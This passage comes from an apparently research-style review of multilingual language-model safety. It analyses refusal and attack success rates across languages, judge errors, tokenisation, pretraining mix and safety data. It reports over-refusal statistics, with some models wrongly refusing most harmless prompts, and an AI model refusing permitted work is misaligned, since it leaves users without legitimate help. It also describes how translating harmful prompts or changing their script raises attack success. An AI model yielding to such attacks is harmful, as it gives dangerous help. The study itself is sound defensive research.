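Newer judges still disagree with people on some answers. Choi and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 agreed with native speakers on 82.9% of 700 answers to adversarial prompts (a kappa of 0.66). On 500 of these answers, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5 agreed with each other much more (0.84) than with people (0.59 and 0.69). They probably make some of the same mistakes, so agreement between two judges is weak evidence that either is right. Choi and colleagues also changed labels at random in 1,000 simulations, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. They note that this does not rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that would create false differences between languages.

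The choice of labels also matters, because an attack can fail without the model refusing. Choi and colleagues count irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. Of two Indian models tested on the Hindi prompts, Param2-17B had a lower attack success rate (24.2%) than Sarvam-105B (34.7%). But Param2 refused only 3.1% of the prompts, compared with 63.7% for Sarvam, and gave irrelevant or incoherent replies to 72.7%. The leading models rarely gave such replies in any of the ten languages.

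Two studies of the same model suggest how much the judging method can change a measured refusal rate. Wang and colleagues, who translated answers into English before judging them, found that Gemma-2-9B complied with about 58% of harmful Yoruba prompts, so it refused about 42%. Aziz and colleagues reported that it refused 66.6%. Compared with Wang and colleagues, they also reported a refusal rate 17.5 points higher for Qwen in Yoruba, but 18 points lower for Llama in Japanese. Other settings may have differed too, but these differences would be expected if Aziz and colleagues' judge counted too many refusals in Yoruba and too few in Japanese.

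### Llama's refusals in Japanese and Korean

Indirect refusals could in principle explain Llama's low refusal rates in Japanese (57.0%) and Korean (50.5%). If GPT-4o-mini missed a third of Llama's refusals, as the institutes' judge did for the second model in Japanese, the true rates would be about 85% and 75%, which are ordinary for Llama in the high and medium tiers.

However, the same judge gave Gemma refusal rates of 89.7% in Japanese and 88.3% in Korean. A judge that missed a third of refusals in a language could not report more than 67% for any model. For missed refusals to explain Llama's results, Llama would have to refuse much less directly than Gemma, perhaps by explaining the problem at length before declining. Aziz and colleagues stopped every answer at 128 tokens, so their judge would not have seen any refusal that came later.

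Indirect refusals may account for some of Llama's shortfall in Japanese and Korean, but Llama probably does refuse less often in these two languages. Its rates in both were still among its lowest with Wang and colleagues' scoring.

Native speakers could settle the question by reading the roughly 246 Japanese and 283 Korean answers that the judge counted as non-refusals, without knowing which model wrote each answer or how the judge had labelled it. About 168 of the Japanese answers (68%) and 129 of the Korean ones (45%) would have to be refusals for Llama's refusal rate to match its average in the other languages of each tier. Native speakers should also check a sample in German or French to see how many refusals the judge misses there, and the models should answer again without the 128-token limit.

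### Sampling

Even with perfect translations and labels, a few hundred prompts give only an estimate of a refusal rate. The usual 95% margin of error for a rate *p* measured on *n* prompts is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 572 prompts and a refusal rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 572), or about 4.1 percentage points. For the 251 adversarial prompts in the institutes' test, it is about 6.2 points at the same rate. The margin shrinks as the rate approaches 0% or 100%. For example, it is 2.5 points for 572 prompts at a rate of 90%.

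The difference between two languages' rates has a wider margin of error than either rate alone, because both rates are uncertain. The table applies this to several gaps from the 23-language study, TukaBench, Faruna's LSR and the institutes' test. The last two rows compare attack success rates, and the others compare refusal rates on harmful prompts.

| Comparison | Prompts per language | Gap (points) | 95% margin (points) |
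|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba above Amharic | 572 | 39.1 | 4.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, Swahili above Khmer | 572 | 11.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Khmer above Swahili | 572 | 8.2 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Yoruba above Sinhala | 572 | 2.1 | 5.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amharic above Hausa | 100 | 42 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, Hausa above Amharic | 100 | 16 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Yoruba above Hausa | 14 | 15 | 37 |
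| Institutes' Model 1, Japanese above English | 251 | 37.4 | 8.1 |
| Institutes' Model 2, Japanese above English | 251 | 10 | 7.8 |

Most of the large gaps are far outside the margin. Gaps just outside it are weaker evidence, because researchers usually notice them after looking at many pairs. The six low-tier languages form 15 pairs per model, or 45 across the three models, so about two pairs would exceed the margin by chance if there were no real differences. A margin that allows for 45 comparisons is about two-thirds wider. Qwen's gap between Khmer and Swahili is just inside this wider margin, but the reversal between Qwen and Gemma still clearly holds, since the two gaps add up to 20 points.

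The margins in the table treat the prompts in each language as separate samples. Studies with parallel prompts can do better by comparing results prompt by prompt, which removes the effect of some requests being harder than others. Korea's team found 127 cases in which an adversarial prompt produced different content in English and Korean and worked in only one of them, 98 in Korean and 29 in English. If the two languages were equally well protected, chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a million tries.

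The formula also assumes that prompts are independent. The institutes' 251 adversarial prompts use only 16 types of attack, and in French both models handled more than 90% of one type safely but only 20% of another. A test with different types of attack could therefore give results well outside the 6-point margin.

### How much of the spread is error

Comparing models limits how much translation can explain. The three models in the 23-language study received the same prompts, so a bad translation should affect them all roughly equally, although a stronger model may guess the meaning where a weaker one fails. Within the low tier, only about 39% of the variance in harmful refusal comes from differences between languages that the three models share, and Amharic alone accounts for two-thirds of that share. The other 61% of the variance depends on the combination of model and language, which translation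 errors would not easily produce.

Sampling error accounts for about 2% of the variance. The share due to judging is harder to estimate, but it would add about 15% if the judge's errors varied by about 5 points between combinations of model and language. If all the variance shared across models were also error, the total would be a little over half of the variance. That is a worst case, since real features of a language would also affect every model, and the back-translation scores show no sign that worse translations lowered refusal. A more plausible guess is that error accounts for a quarter to a third of the variance, which would make most of the spread within the low tier real.

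Measurement error could account for a larger share of other gaps. It may explain much of Llama's shortfall in Japanese and Korean, and could fully explain most gaps below about 10 points. Many of the differences between languages in the strongest recent models are that small. The share due to measurement error can't be estimated for LinguaSafe and XL-SafetyBench because their prompts differ between languages.

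## Tokenisation

Swahili ranks first in its tier in Gemma and near the bottom in Qwen, so the cause must be how the companies built the two models. The tokeniser is the easiest part to inspect because developers of open models publish it. Tokenisers split text into much smaller pieces in some languages than in others, even within a resource tier, and some researchers suspect that this weakens refusal.

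### How byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary

Most current tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, a procedure that developers run on a sample of text before pretraining. The starting vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it can already spell out any text. The procedure counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. In English, "t" and "h" might merge early into "th", and "th" and "e" later into "the". These two steps repeat until the vocabulary reaches a set size, such as 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 or 256,000 for Gemma 2.

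Tokenisers merge frequent sequences into single tokens, so a language with little text in the training sample gets few merges of its own. Swahili can reuse many merges from English and other languages in the Latin alphabet, but Amharic shares its script with only a few languages. Amharic also starts with more tokens per character, because UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores an Amharic character as three bytes and a plain Latin letter as one. A five-character Amharic word with no merges therefore takes 15 tokens.

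*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) gives some extreme examples. GPT-2's tokeniser split the four-letter Bulgarian word for "why" into six tokens, and GPT-4's split a word meaning "you" in Shan, a language of Myanmar, into nine.

Before merging, most tokenisers cut text into chunks that roughly correspond to words, and no merge can cross a boundary between chunks. GPT-2's rule, which many later tokenisers copied, treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. In scripts such as those of Nepali, Sinhala and Khmer, many vowels are marks attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard does not class these marks as letters. The rule therefore cuts a word at every vowel sign, and training the tokeniser on more text does not remove these cuts.

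Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, showed that under this rule Nepali can never average fewer than 4.67 tokens per word. When they raised Nepali's share of the tokeniser's training text from 5% to 95%, the average changed by 1.7%. With a corrected rule, the same increase changed it by 33.9%. Two languages with equal amounts of text can therefore be tokenised very differently because of how Unicode classifies their vowels.

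### Fertility

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word:

fertility = number of tokens / number of words

Petrov and colleagues used a related measure, the total number of tokens for the same sentences in different languages. In 2023, GPT-4's tokeniser needed 1.6 times as many tokens for Italian as for English, 11.7 times as many for Burmese and 12.5 times as many for Odia. The gaps are much smaller with some newer tokenisers. The table gives fertility for three low-tier languages, as measured in *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026).

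| Tokeniser | Swahili | Yoruba | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 11.91 |
| Qwen 3 | 2.51 | 2.93 | 6.45 |
| Gemma 4 | 2.08 | 2.55 | 3.04 |

Somide measured these tokens-per-word rates on FLORES-200+, a set of professionally translated sentences. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that sentences in the original FLORES-200 average 21 words. For a harmless 21-word sentence, Llama 3.1 would use about 52 tokens in Swahili (21 × 2.46) and 250 in Amharic (21 × 11.91), while Gemma 4 would use about 44 and 64. The gap between translations of the same sentence is usually smaller, because Amharic attaches articles and many prepositions to other words and so needs fewer words.

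The Qwen 3 figures probably also hold for Qwen2.5, the model that Aziz and colleagues tested. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found that the two generations' tokenisers gave identical output on 1,000 texts, although all were in Latin letters. Gemma 4's tokeniser is newer than Gemma 2's and is only a rough guide to it. Fertility has no clear meaning in Khmer and Burmese, which are written without spaces between words.

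### From fragments to refusal

If a tokeniser splits a harmful word into fragments that also occur in many unrelated words, the model must combine the fragments to recover the word's meaning, and may represent that meaning more weakly than it would from a single token. Because refusal depends on the model detecting that a request is harmful, the weaker representation may fail to trigger a refusal. Faruna proposes a version of this hypothesis, in which English-dominated safety training ties refusal to English token sequences, but does not test the role of tokenisation.

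For languages in the same tier, the hypothesis predicts that models will refuse fewer harmful requests where fertility is higher. Refusals of harmless requests should not fall in the same way, so selectivity should also be lower. Languages should change rank between models when the tokenisers treat them differently. A Latin-script language such as Swahili should usually do better than Amharic or Sinhala, especially in models whose tokenisers handle the scripts of those two languages badly.

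### IndicSafe's check for unknown tokens

Of the safety benchmarks discussed so far, only IndicSafe included a check on tokenisation. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri ran 5,000 of its prompts through two multilingual tokenisers, IndicBERT and XLM-R, and counted unknown tokens, which are placeholders that some tokenisers insert for characters missing from their vocabulary. They found none in any of the twelve languages, so they concluded that gaps in script coverage were unlikely to explain the differences in safety.

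This is weak evidence, because neither tokeniser belongs to any of the ten models Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested. IndicBERT's tokeniser, which was built for Indian languages, averaged 1.325 tokens per word on the prompts, and XLM-R's averaged 1.469. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) reports an average of 10.43 tokens per word for Llama 3.1 8B across eleven languages in Indian-derived scripts. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri tested a larger Llama 3.1 model, which presumably has the same tokeniser. If so, it would split words in these scripts about seven times as finely as the tokenisers they checked.

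A count of unknown tokens also cannot detect fragmentation, because a tokeniser that can fall back on single bytes never produces an unknown token, however badly it covers a script. GPT-4's tokeniser produced none in Odia either, yet it used 12.5 times as many tokens as in English. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri acknowledge that tokenisers still differ in how finely they segment text, but they did not compare segmentation with refusal rates. That comparison would be simple for the open models, since it needs only their published tokenisers and the existing prompts.

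### Fertility and refusal in the low tier

Some of the results from Aziz and colleagues fit the hypothesis. Llama and Qwen are both most selective in Swahili, less selective in Yoruba and hardly selective at all in Amharic, and fertility rises in the same order. But the drops in selectivity do not match the sizes of the increases in fertility. Yoruba's fertility in Llama is only 17% higher than Swahili's, yet selectivity falls from 38 points to 11. Amharic's fertility is about four times Yoruba's, but selectivity falls by only another 8 points, although it had little further to fall. Swahili also has far more text than the other two languages, which could produce the same order.

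Gemma 2 doesn't follow this order, as its selectivity is higher in Amharic (58 points) than in Yoruba (36). Its tokeniser very likely splits Amharic more finely than Yoruba, since even Gemma 4's improved tokeniser does.

The Sinhala results are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Qwen2.5 refused 41% of harmful prompts in Sinhala and 23% in Swahili, while Gemma 2 refused 67% in Sinhala and 86% in Swahili. Under the hypothesis, Sinhala should have done worse relative to Swahili in Qwen than in Gemma, because only Qwen's tokeniser splits Sinhala words at vowel signs.

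Among the low-tier languages, the figures show no general advantage for the Latin alphabet either. Qwen's average selectivity is 8.8 points in Swahili and Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet, and 18.5 in the four languages that do not. The averages are almost equal in Gemma (60.7 and 59.9) and slightly favour the non-Latin scripts in Llama (24.4 and 27.7). However, the Latin-script group has only two languages, and Yoruba's high refusal rate on harmless prompts lowers the group's average.

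*FineWeb2* (2025) reports that Swahili's fertility on Wikipedia text is 1.84 with Gemma's tokeniser, 2.07 with Llama 3's and 2.16 with Qwen2.5's. Across these models, refusal of harmful Swahili prompts falls as fertility rises, at 86%, 39% and 23% respectively. However, a difference of about one token in every three words is unlikely to account for a 63-percentage-point difference in refusal.

Larger differences between tokenisers do not reliably produce larger differences in refusal. Regmi and colleagues measured Nepali fertility at 6.57 for Qwen2.5 and 3.76 for Llama 3. Hindi uses the same script, so Qwen probably also splits Hindi into more tokens than Llama does, but the two models refused almost the same share of harmful Hindi prompts (66% and 67%).

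### Fertility and ability

The hypothesis also assumes that heavy splitting weakens a model's grasp of a language. Somide compared GPT-4o's fertility in 15 African languages with its accuracy on tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics, and found a correlation of 0.04. Fertility was 1.5 times the English level in Wolof and 7.4 times in Amharic, but GPT-4o's average accuracy was 37% in Wolof and 59% in Amharic. Amharic was the only language in the comparison with a non-Latin script, so the comparison is weak evidence about heavy splitting in general. It does show that a model can perform moderately well despite heavy splitting, and that light splitting does not guarantee good performance.

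*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* similarly found that, of three small models, Gemma-2-2B had the tokeniser that split words least but was the worst at predicting Nepali text. The models differ in many other ways, so this shows only that other differences can outweigh the tokeniser. *TokEval* (2026), a toolkit for comparing tokenisers, cautions that its fairness measures capture tokenisation efficiency and do not directly measure a model's ability in each language.

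GPT-4o and GPT-5 share a tokeniser that averages 8.97 tokens per word in Amharic and 2.26 in Yoruba, and GPT-5.2 probably uses it too. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's refusal rate for harmful prompts translated into Amharic was 28 points higher than GPT-4o's. Both models refused more often in Amharic than in Yoruba. Splitting words into many tokens therefore does not prevent a capable model from refusing plain requests.

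Tokenisation may still matter for harder ones. GPT-5.2 gave many off-target answers to the newly written Amharic prompts, as would be expected if it sometimes failed to understand a fragmented prompt. But it rarely gave such answers to the translated prompts, which would have had similar fertility.

The Llama models provide some evidence for the hypothesis. Between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4, Amharic's fertility dropped from 11.91 to 3.74, while Yoruba's changed much less. As the hypothesis predicts, refusal of harmful prompts rose more in Amharic (66 points) than in Yoruba (37 points) between Aziz and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B and Akinode and colleagues' tests of Llama 4 Maverick. However, Llama 4 Maverick is also far larger and was trained on ten times as much multilingual text, and the two studies used different prompts.

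### Script

Script can affect refusal in ways that fertility does not measure. Ifebi and colleagues concluded that its effect is independent of resource level. When they rewrote prompts in a different script without changing the language, refusal changed sharply in all three models they tested, and the effect depended more on the script a language normally uses than on its resource tier.

Part of this result looks doubtful. Scottish Gaelic already uses the Latin alphabet, so converting it to Latin letters should have changed very little. Yet the attack success rate on Qwen fell from 90% with ordinary translation to zero. The drop seems more likely to come from some other change to the prompts, or from an error in processing or scoring the answers, than from the script. The general finding may still hold for other languages, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

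The experiment also cannot separate the effect of tokenisation from the effect of familiarity. Text in an unusual script produces different tokens, but the model has also rarely seen such text in pretraining and probably never in safety training. Either the tokens or the unfamiliarity could change whether the model refuses.

### Changing only the tokeniser

The best test would be to measure refusal in models that differ only in their tokenisers, but no published study appears to have done this. Regmi and colleagues came closest by training three small models, each with 268 million parameters, that differed only in their tokenisers. Correcting the tokeniser's rule for vowel signs cut Nepali fertility from 4.78 to 1.58. With equal computing power, the corrected model predicted unseen Nepali text better, using 4.43% fewer bits per byte.

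That gain is real but modest for a threefold drop in fertility. It suggests that models can learn to combine fragments fairly well, though better prediction of ordinary text may not lead directly to better recognition of harm.

Extending the experiment to refusal would require larger models that can follow instructions in Nepali. Researchers would give both versions the same pretraining text and safety training, then compare their refusals of harmful and harmless Nepali prompts. English would be the control, since the correction raised its fertility by only 2.1%. If fragmentation weakens refusal, the corrected model should distinguish harmful from harmless prompts better than the uncorrected model in Nepali, and about equally well in English.

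## The pretraining mix

Researchers usually call two languages similarly resourced when they have similar shares of the public web. But developers change the proportions of languages when they prepare a model's training text. If Google trained Gemma 2 on far more Swahili than Alibaba used for Qwen2.5, that difference could explain why Swahili ranks high in one model and low in the other, and Common Crawl shares would not show it.

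### From web text to training text

Before training, developers remove duplicate pages and filter out spam and text that a classifier rates as poor. These steps can remove a much larger share of the text in one language than in another. If most pages in a language repeat the same few religious or news texts, for example, removing duplicates leaves far less text than expected from the language's share of the crawl.

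Some developers then upsample smaller languages, giving them a larger share of the training data than they have on the web. One common formula raises each language's share to a power α between 0 and 1, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If English has 4,000 times as much text as another language, an α of 0.3 cuts the ratio to 4,000^0.3, or about 12. Two languages with equal shares stay equal under this formula, but they can still end up with different amounts of text if a developer licenses books or generates synthetic text in only one of them.

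*Apertus* (2025), the technical report on two open Swiss models, describes training them on 15 trillion tokens covering 1,811 languages. The team first dropped text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, which removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. For 20 well-resourced languages other than English, it then kept the third of the web text that a classifier rated highest. It kept a random third of the text in smaller languages, to preserve the proportions found on the web. One of the 20 languages and a smaller one could therefore have nearly equal amounts of text but of very different quality.

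The team also removed the most toxic 5% of documents in nine languages, including Polish but not Czech. This may leave less harmful text in the Polish training data than in the Czech data, but how that affects refusal is unknown.

The report's token counts give the approximate make-up of the text for each stage of training the larger model.

| Training stage (trillions of tokens) | English web text (%) | Web text in other languages (%) | Code and mathematics (%) |
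|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 56 | 41 | 3 |
| 5–9 | 58 | 39 | 3 |
| 9–12 | 56 | 38 | 6 |
| 12–13.5 | 56 | 34 | 10 |
| 13.5–15 | 54 | 33 | 11 |

English makes up 58% to 62% of the web text in these stages, compared with a little over 40% of Common Crawl pages. The team kept the other languages in roughly the same proportions as on the web, so for Apertus, crawl share should be a fair guide to how much web text two smaller languages have relative to each other.

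### What developers disclose

Few widely used models come with this much information. *Apertus* counts a model as fully open only if its developers release the training data as well as the model. OLMo 2, EuroLLM and SmolLM qualify, so anyone can count the languages in their data. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss do not, so outsiders cannot check whether Gemma 2 was trained on more Swahili than Qwen2.5.

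Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange (2024), in *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI*, had difficulty even finding out which languages the leading models supported. OpenAI and Google listed 22 of the EU's 24 official languages for ChatGPT and Gemini, leaving out Irish and Maltese. Mistral listed seven for its models, Meta six and Anthropic three.

### Web share and attack success in the EU's languages

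Kanepajs and colleagues then tested how well web share predicts attack success. They used Google Translate to put 100 harmful prompts, and 100 harmless ones that models tend to refuse wrongly, into all 24 official EU languages. Five models from mid-2024 answered them, and GPT-4o mini sorted the answers into accepted, rejected and unclear. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression:

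P = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁X))

P is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer, and X is the logarithm of the language's crawl share. A negative β₁ means that attacks succeed more often in languages with less text. The relationship was statistically significant for only two of the models. The table gives their coefficients and the attack success rates predicted from them. The predictions take X as the natural logarithm of the percentage share because this fits the published coefficients best.

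| | GPT-4o | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | −2.71 | −2.53 |
| β₁ | −0.15 | −0.19 |
| Predicted rate in English (43.8% of the crawl) | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Predicted rate in Slovenian (0.16%) | 8.1% | 10.1% |
| Predicted rate in Maltese (0.0044%) | 13.1% | 18.3% |

The effect is real but gradual. English has about 10,000 times as much web text as Maltese, and between them the predicted rate rises by roughly 9 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Mistral Large 2. Three languages (English, Irish and Maltese) account for about two-thirds of the spread in X, so the slopes depend heavily on them.

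Kanepajs and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the rates for each language against web share. The slopes and p-values imply that web share explained about a third of the variation between languages for GPT-4o and half for Mistral Large 2. With 100 prompts per language, sampling error alone would produce about three-quarters of the leftover variation, and the remainder is not statistically significant in either model. The study therefore offers no clear evidence that rates differ between EU languages with similar web shares in these two models, although it was too small to detect gaps of a few points.

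The three other models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. Claude and Gemini gave harmful answers only about 1% of the time, so there was little variation for web share to predict. They also wrongly refused about 71% and 89% of the harmless prompts, respectively. No model's rate of refusing harmless prompts varied significantly with web share.

Translation errors add some doubt. A native speaker checked 19 harmful Latvian prompts that GPT-4o had answered and found that translation had made two of them harmless. In one, a request for ways to take advantage of marginalised groups in business had become a request for ways to use those groups' advantages.

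These results come from 2024 models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores on English prompts with scores on prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both sets, and GPT-4o scored almost the same on each (0.56 and 0.57). Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, which implies an average of about 0.49 in the other three.

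### Understanding the request

The pretraining mix could affect refusal through comprehension. A model trained on little text in a language may understand a request too poorly to recognize that it is harmful. Aziz and colleagues attribute versions of this view to Wang and colleagues, who studied refusal in 14 languages, and to Verma and Bharadwaj. If this view is right, a model's refusal rates should differ between languages in the same resource tier when its ability in those languages differs.

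Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in many languages, allows a rough check. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports Llama-3.1-8B's scores on it, along with the model's attack success rate on RefusEU, the paper's set of 1,400 harmful prompts in each of 12 European languages. Aziz and colleagues tested the same model's refusals, so the three results can be compared.

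| Language | Tier by crawl share | Global-MMLU score (%) | Harmful refusal rate, Aziz and colleagues (%) | Attack success rate, Krasnodębska and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | High | 65.9 | 92.7 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | High | 57.0 | 87.9 | 2.90 |
| French | High | 56.2 | 90.7 | 1.55 |
| Portuguese | High | 55.8 | – | 3.55 |
| Italian | High | 54.9 | 87.4 | 2.85 |
| German | High | 54.1 | 81.3 | 0.65 |
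| Chinese | High | 53.1 | 82.0 | – |
| Czech | High | 50.9 | – | 12.95 |
| Polish | High | 50.2 | 80.6 | 2.25 |
| Korean | Medium | 48.2 | 50.5 | – |
| Lithuanian | Medium | 42.1 | – | 15.40 |

Across the seven high-tier languages with both figures, Llama's Global-MMLU scores and harmful refusal rates correlate at 0.84, and leaving out English barely changes this. The scores seem to predict refusal better than a language's share of web text does. German has more web text than French, Spanish or Italian, but Llama scored lower in German and refused fewer harmful prompts. This is the best within-tier evidence for the comprehension hypothesis, although it comes from one model and seven languages.

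Other comparisons don't fit this explanation well. Llama scored only 2 points lower in Korean than in Polish, yet its refusal rate on harmful prompts was 30 points lower. Indirect refusals that the judge missed may account for part of that gap. On RefusEU, attacks succeeded nearly six times as often in Czech as in Polish, even though Llama scored slightly higher in Czech on Global-MMLU. German has one of the lowest attack success rates on RefusEU, yet in the 23-language study Llama refused fewer harmful prompts in German than in most other high-tier languages.

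Language models generated RefusEU's prompts separately in each language, so the prompts are not parallel and the Czech ones may be harder. But the larger Llama-3.1-70B had about the same attack success rate in Czech (2.8%) and Polish (3.3%). Harder prompts are therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap in the smaller model.

If models understood low-resource languages too poorly to recognise harm, they should also have trouble with harmless requests. The three models in the 23-language study refused only about 10% of harmless prompts in the low tier, but this is weaker evidence of comprehension than it seems. The study's judge usually counted garbled answers as non-refusals, so a model that misread most of the harmless prompts could still have a low refusal rate.

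Models' answers when they fail to refuse are more informative. A model can hardly give useful help with a request it has not understood, so poor comprehension should mostly produce muddled answers. Human labels from TukaBench fit that prediction in Amharic but not in Hausa, which has a similar amount of text. About 63% of the models' answers to harmful Amharic prompts neither refused nor gave harmful help, compared with about 10% in Hausa.

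Poor comprehension could still lower refusal rates in Hausa if the models understood what a user wanted but missed the word or phrase that showed it was dangerous. General knowledge tests would not detect this. A better test would be to have the models explain each harmful request in English, then check whether they refused less often when the explanation left out the harm.

### Borrowing from a related language

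A language may also benefit from text in related languages. Malay is close enough to Indonesian that a model can apply much of what it learns in one to the other, and the nine models in LinguaSafe did almost as well in Malay, on average, as in the high tier. Czech and Slovak are similarly close. Czech has about two and a half times as much web text as Slovak, yet Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rates on RefusEU were nearly equal, at 13.0% in Czech and 12.2% in Slovak.

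Slovenian and Lithuanian are harder for this hypothesis to explain. Their web shares are almost identical (0.161% and 0.155%), but Slovenian has several Slavic relatives with much more text, whereas Lithuanian's only close living relative is Latvian, which has even less. Slovenian should be safer under the hypothesis, but attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded more often in Slovenian (33.7%) than in Lithuanian (15.4%). The order was the same in the 70B model, though the gap was much smaller (7.4% and 4.9%).

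Script may limit how much a model can draw on a related language. Qwen2.5-14B refused 75% of harmful prompts in Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian and uses nearly the same alphabet. It refused only 8% in Tajik, a form of Persian written in Cyrillic, although the smaller Qwen2.5-7B refused 67% in Persian. Tajik words share almost no tokens with their Persian equivalents, so a model cannot match them by spelling.

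Krasnodębska and colleagues tested directly whether training a model to refuse in one language also makes it refuse in related ones. They started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B that others had modified to remove most of its ability to refuse, then trained separate copies to refuse in one language each. The copy trained in Slovak had an attack success rate of 4.6% in Czech and 17.1% in Slovenian, so the closest relative benefited most. The copy trained in English had a lower rate in Czech, at 2.4%, and also a lower rate in Latvian than the copy trained in Lithuanian (6.2% compared with 13.8%). Being related to a well-covered language seems to help, but it matters less than how well the model already handles the language used for safety training.

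### Changing only the mix

A clean test needs two models that differ only in their language mix, with the same size, tokeniser and safety training. One might get ten times as much Slovenian text as the other, in place of some of the English. If refusal depends on comprehension, that model should score higher on Global-MMLU in Slovenian and refuse more harmful Slovenian requests. If training on one language also helps with related languages, the model should also refuse more harmful requests in Croatian, even though it got no extra Croatian text.

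To choose its data, the Apertus team took a partly trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, continued training it on 100 billion tokens of several mixes, and compared the results on standard benchmarks. The mixes differed mainly in their English sources. The same procedure could vary the share of one language instead. This would be cheaper than training two large models from scratch, although measuring refusal reliably would probably require a larger model than the one Apertus used.

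Existing open models allow a rougher comparison. Before safety training, Apertus-8B and OLMo2-7B had similar scores on the English version of the knowledge test (61.6% and 60.5%). On the multilingual version, Global-MMLU, Apertus scored 55.3% and OLMo 2, whose developers did not focus on other languages, scored 41.1%. Both teams published their training data, so researchers could check whether Apertus's advantage in refusal is largest in the languages where it had the most additional text. They would still have to allow for the models' different tokenisers and safety training.

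## Languages covered by safety training data

Safety training is easier to vary than tokenisation or the pretraining mix, because researchers can take a finished open model, train it on a few thousand refusals in chosen languages and measure where refusal improves. If safety data explain the gaps in refusal rates between languages with similar amounts of text, those languages should have different amounts of usable safety data. Training a model on refusals in one of them should also improve refusal more in that language than in a comparable language left out of the training.

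### Safety data by language

Most open safety data are in English. Röttger and colleagues (2025), whom Krasnodębska and colleagues cite, surveyed 144 datasets for testing or improving safety and found that 113 (78.5%) were in English only.

The remaining data cover some languages better than others. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, which has 386,000 examples in nine languages including Hindi and Thai, and SEALSBench, which has 266,000 prompts in nine languages for use in Southeast Asia. Both are used to train guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts and answers, rather than to teach a chatbot itself to refuse. Lemofouet and colleagues also found fewer safety benchmarks for African languages than for those of other multilingual regions. A larger dataset is not always more effective, since in a Hindi study they review, 40,000 carefully filtered examples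 worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones.

Onuoha and colleagues audited 21 multilingual resources to check what each contains in a given language. They treated each language within a resource as a separate slice, which gave seven slices in Hausa, ten in Swahili and eight in French. For each slice they filled in the same 31 fields, including who wrote the text, whether native speakers reviewed it and what the licence allows. They compared each paper's claims with its tables and with the files its authors had released. One person then rated each slice for six types of gap.

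| Type of gap | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin: text is translated or synthetic, sometimes despite claims that native speakers wrote it | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Agreement: annotators disagree, or nobody reports whether they agree | Mixed | Severe | Moderate |
| Access: data are unreleased, restricted or unlicensed | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
| Coverage: some types of harm have no native text | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
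| Reuse: several datasets contain the same text | Mild | Severe | Mild |
| Measured quality: translation scores from a shared pipeline | One part below the pass mark | Above the pass mark | Not measured |

Hausa and Swahili are both low-resource by their share of web crawl data, so the differences between them fall within one resource tier. The clearest comparison comes from UbuntuGuard, which used the same translation process for both languages, with a pass mark of 70. The Swahili policy documents scored 93.30. The Hausa ones scored 66.37, below the pass mark, but UbuntuGuard released both. The TukaBench paper describes 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release contains only 300. No Hausa resource in the audit covers self-harm.

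Swahili has less material than you would expect from its ten slices, because four of its datasets draw on the same pool of tweets. Much of the native text in both languages consists of tweets labelled for hate speech or sentiment. These tweets can be used to train a classifier, but they contain no refusals for a chatbot to learn from.

The audit therefore supports the idea that languages in the same tier differ in their safety data. Refusal rates are loosely consistent with this, since no model with published per-language results on TukaBench's translated prompts refused less often in Swahili than in Hausa. However, Swahili also has almost four times as much text as Hausa in MADLAD-400, which could also explain the pattern. The audit covers only public data, and the large companies may have much more private data.

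### Training on translated examples

An early experiment suggested that adding safety data would do little for low-resource languages. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) machine-translated an English safety dataset into nine other languages and used it to train Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. The high-resource languages were English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource languages were Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

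They compared two methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce acceptable answers to harmful prompts. Preference training first trains a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. For each pair, the reward model minimises

loss = −log σ(R⁺ − R⁻)

R⁺ and R⁻ are its scores for the preferred and rejected answers, and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximise

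R − β log(π / π₀)

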